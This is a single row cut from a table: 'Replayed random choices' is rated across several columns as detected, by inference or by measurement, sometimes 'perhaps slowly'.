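| Replayed random choices | Inferred: detect | Inferred: detect, perhaps slowly | Inferred: detect, perhaps slowly | Measured: detect | Inferred: detect |
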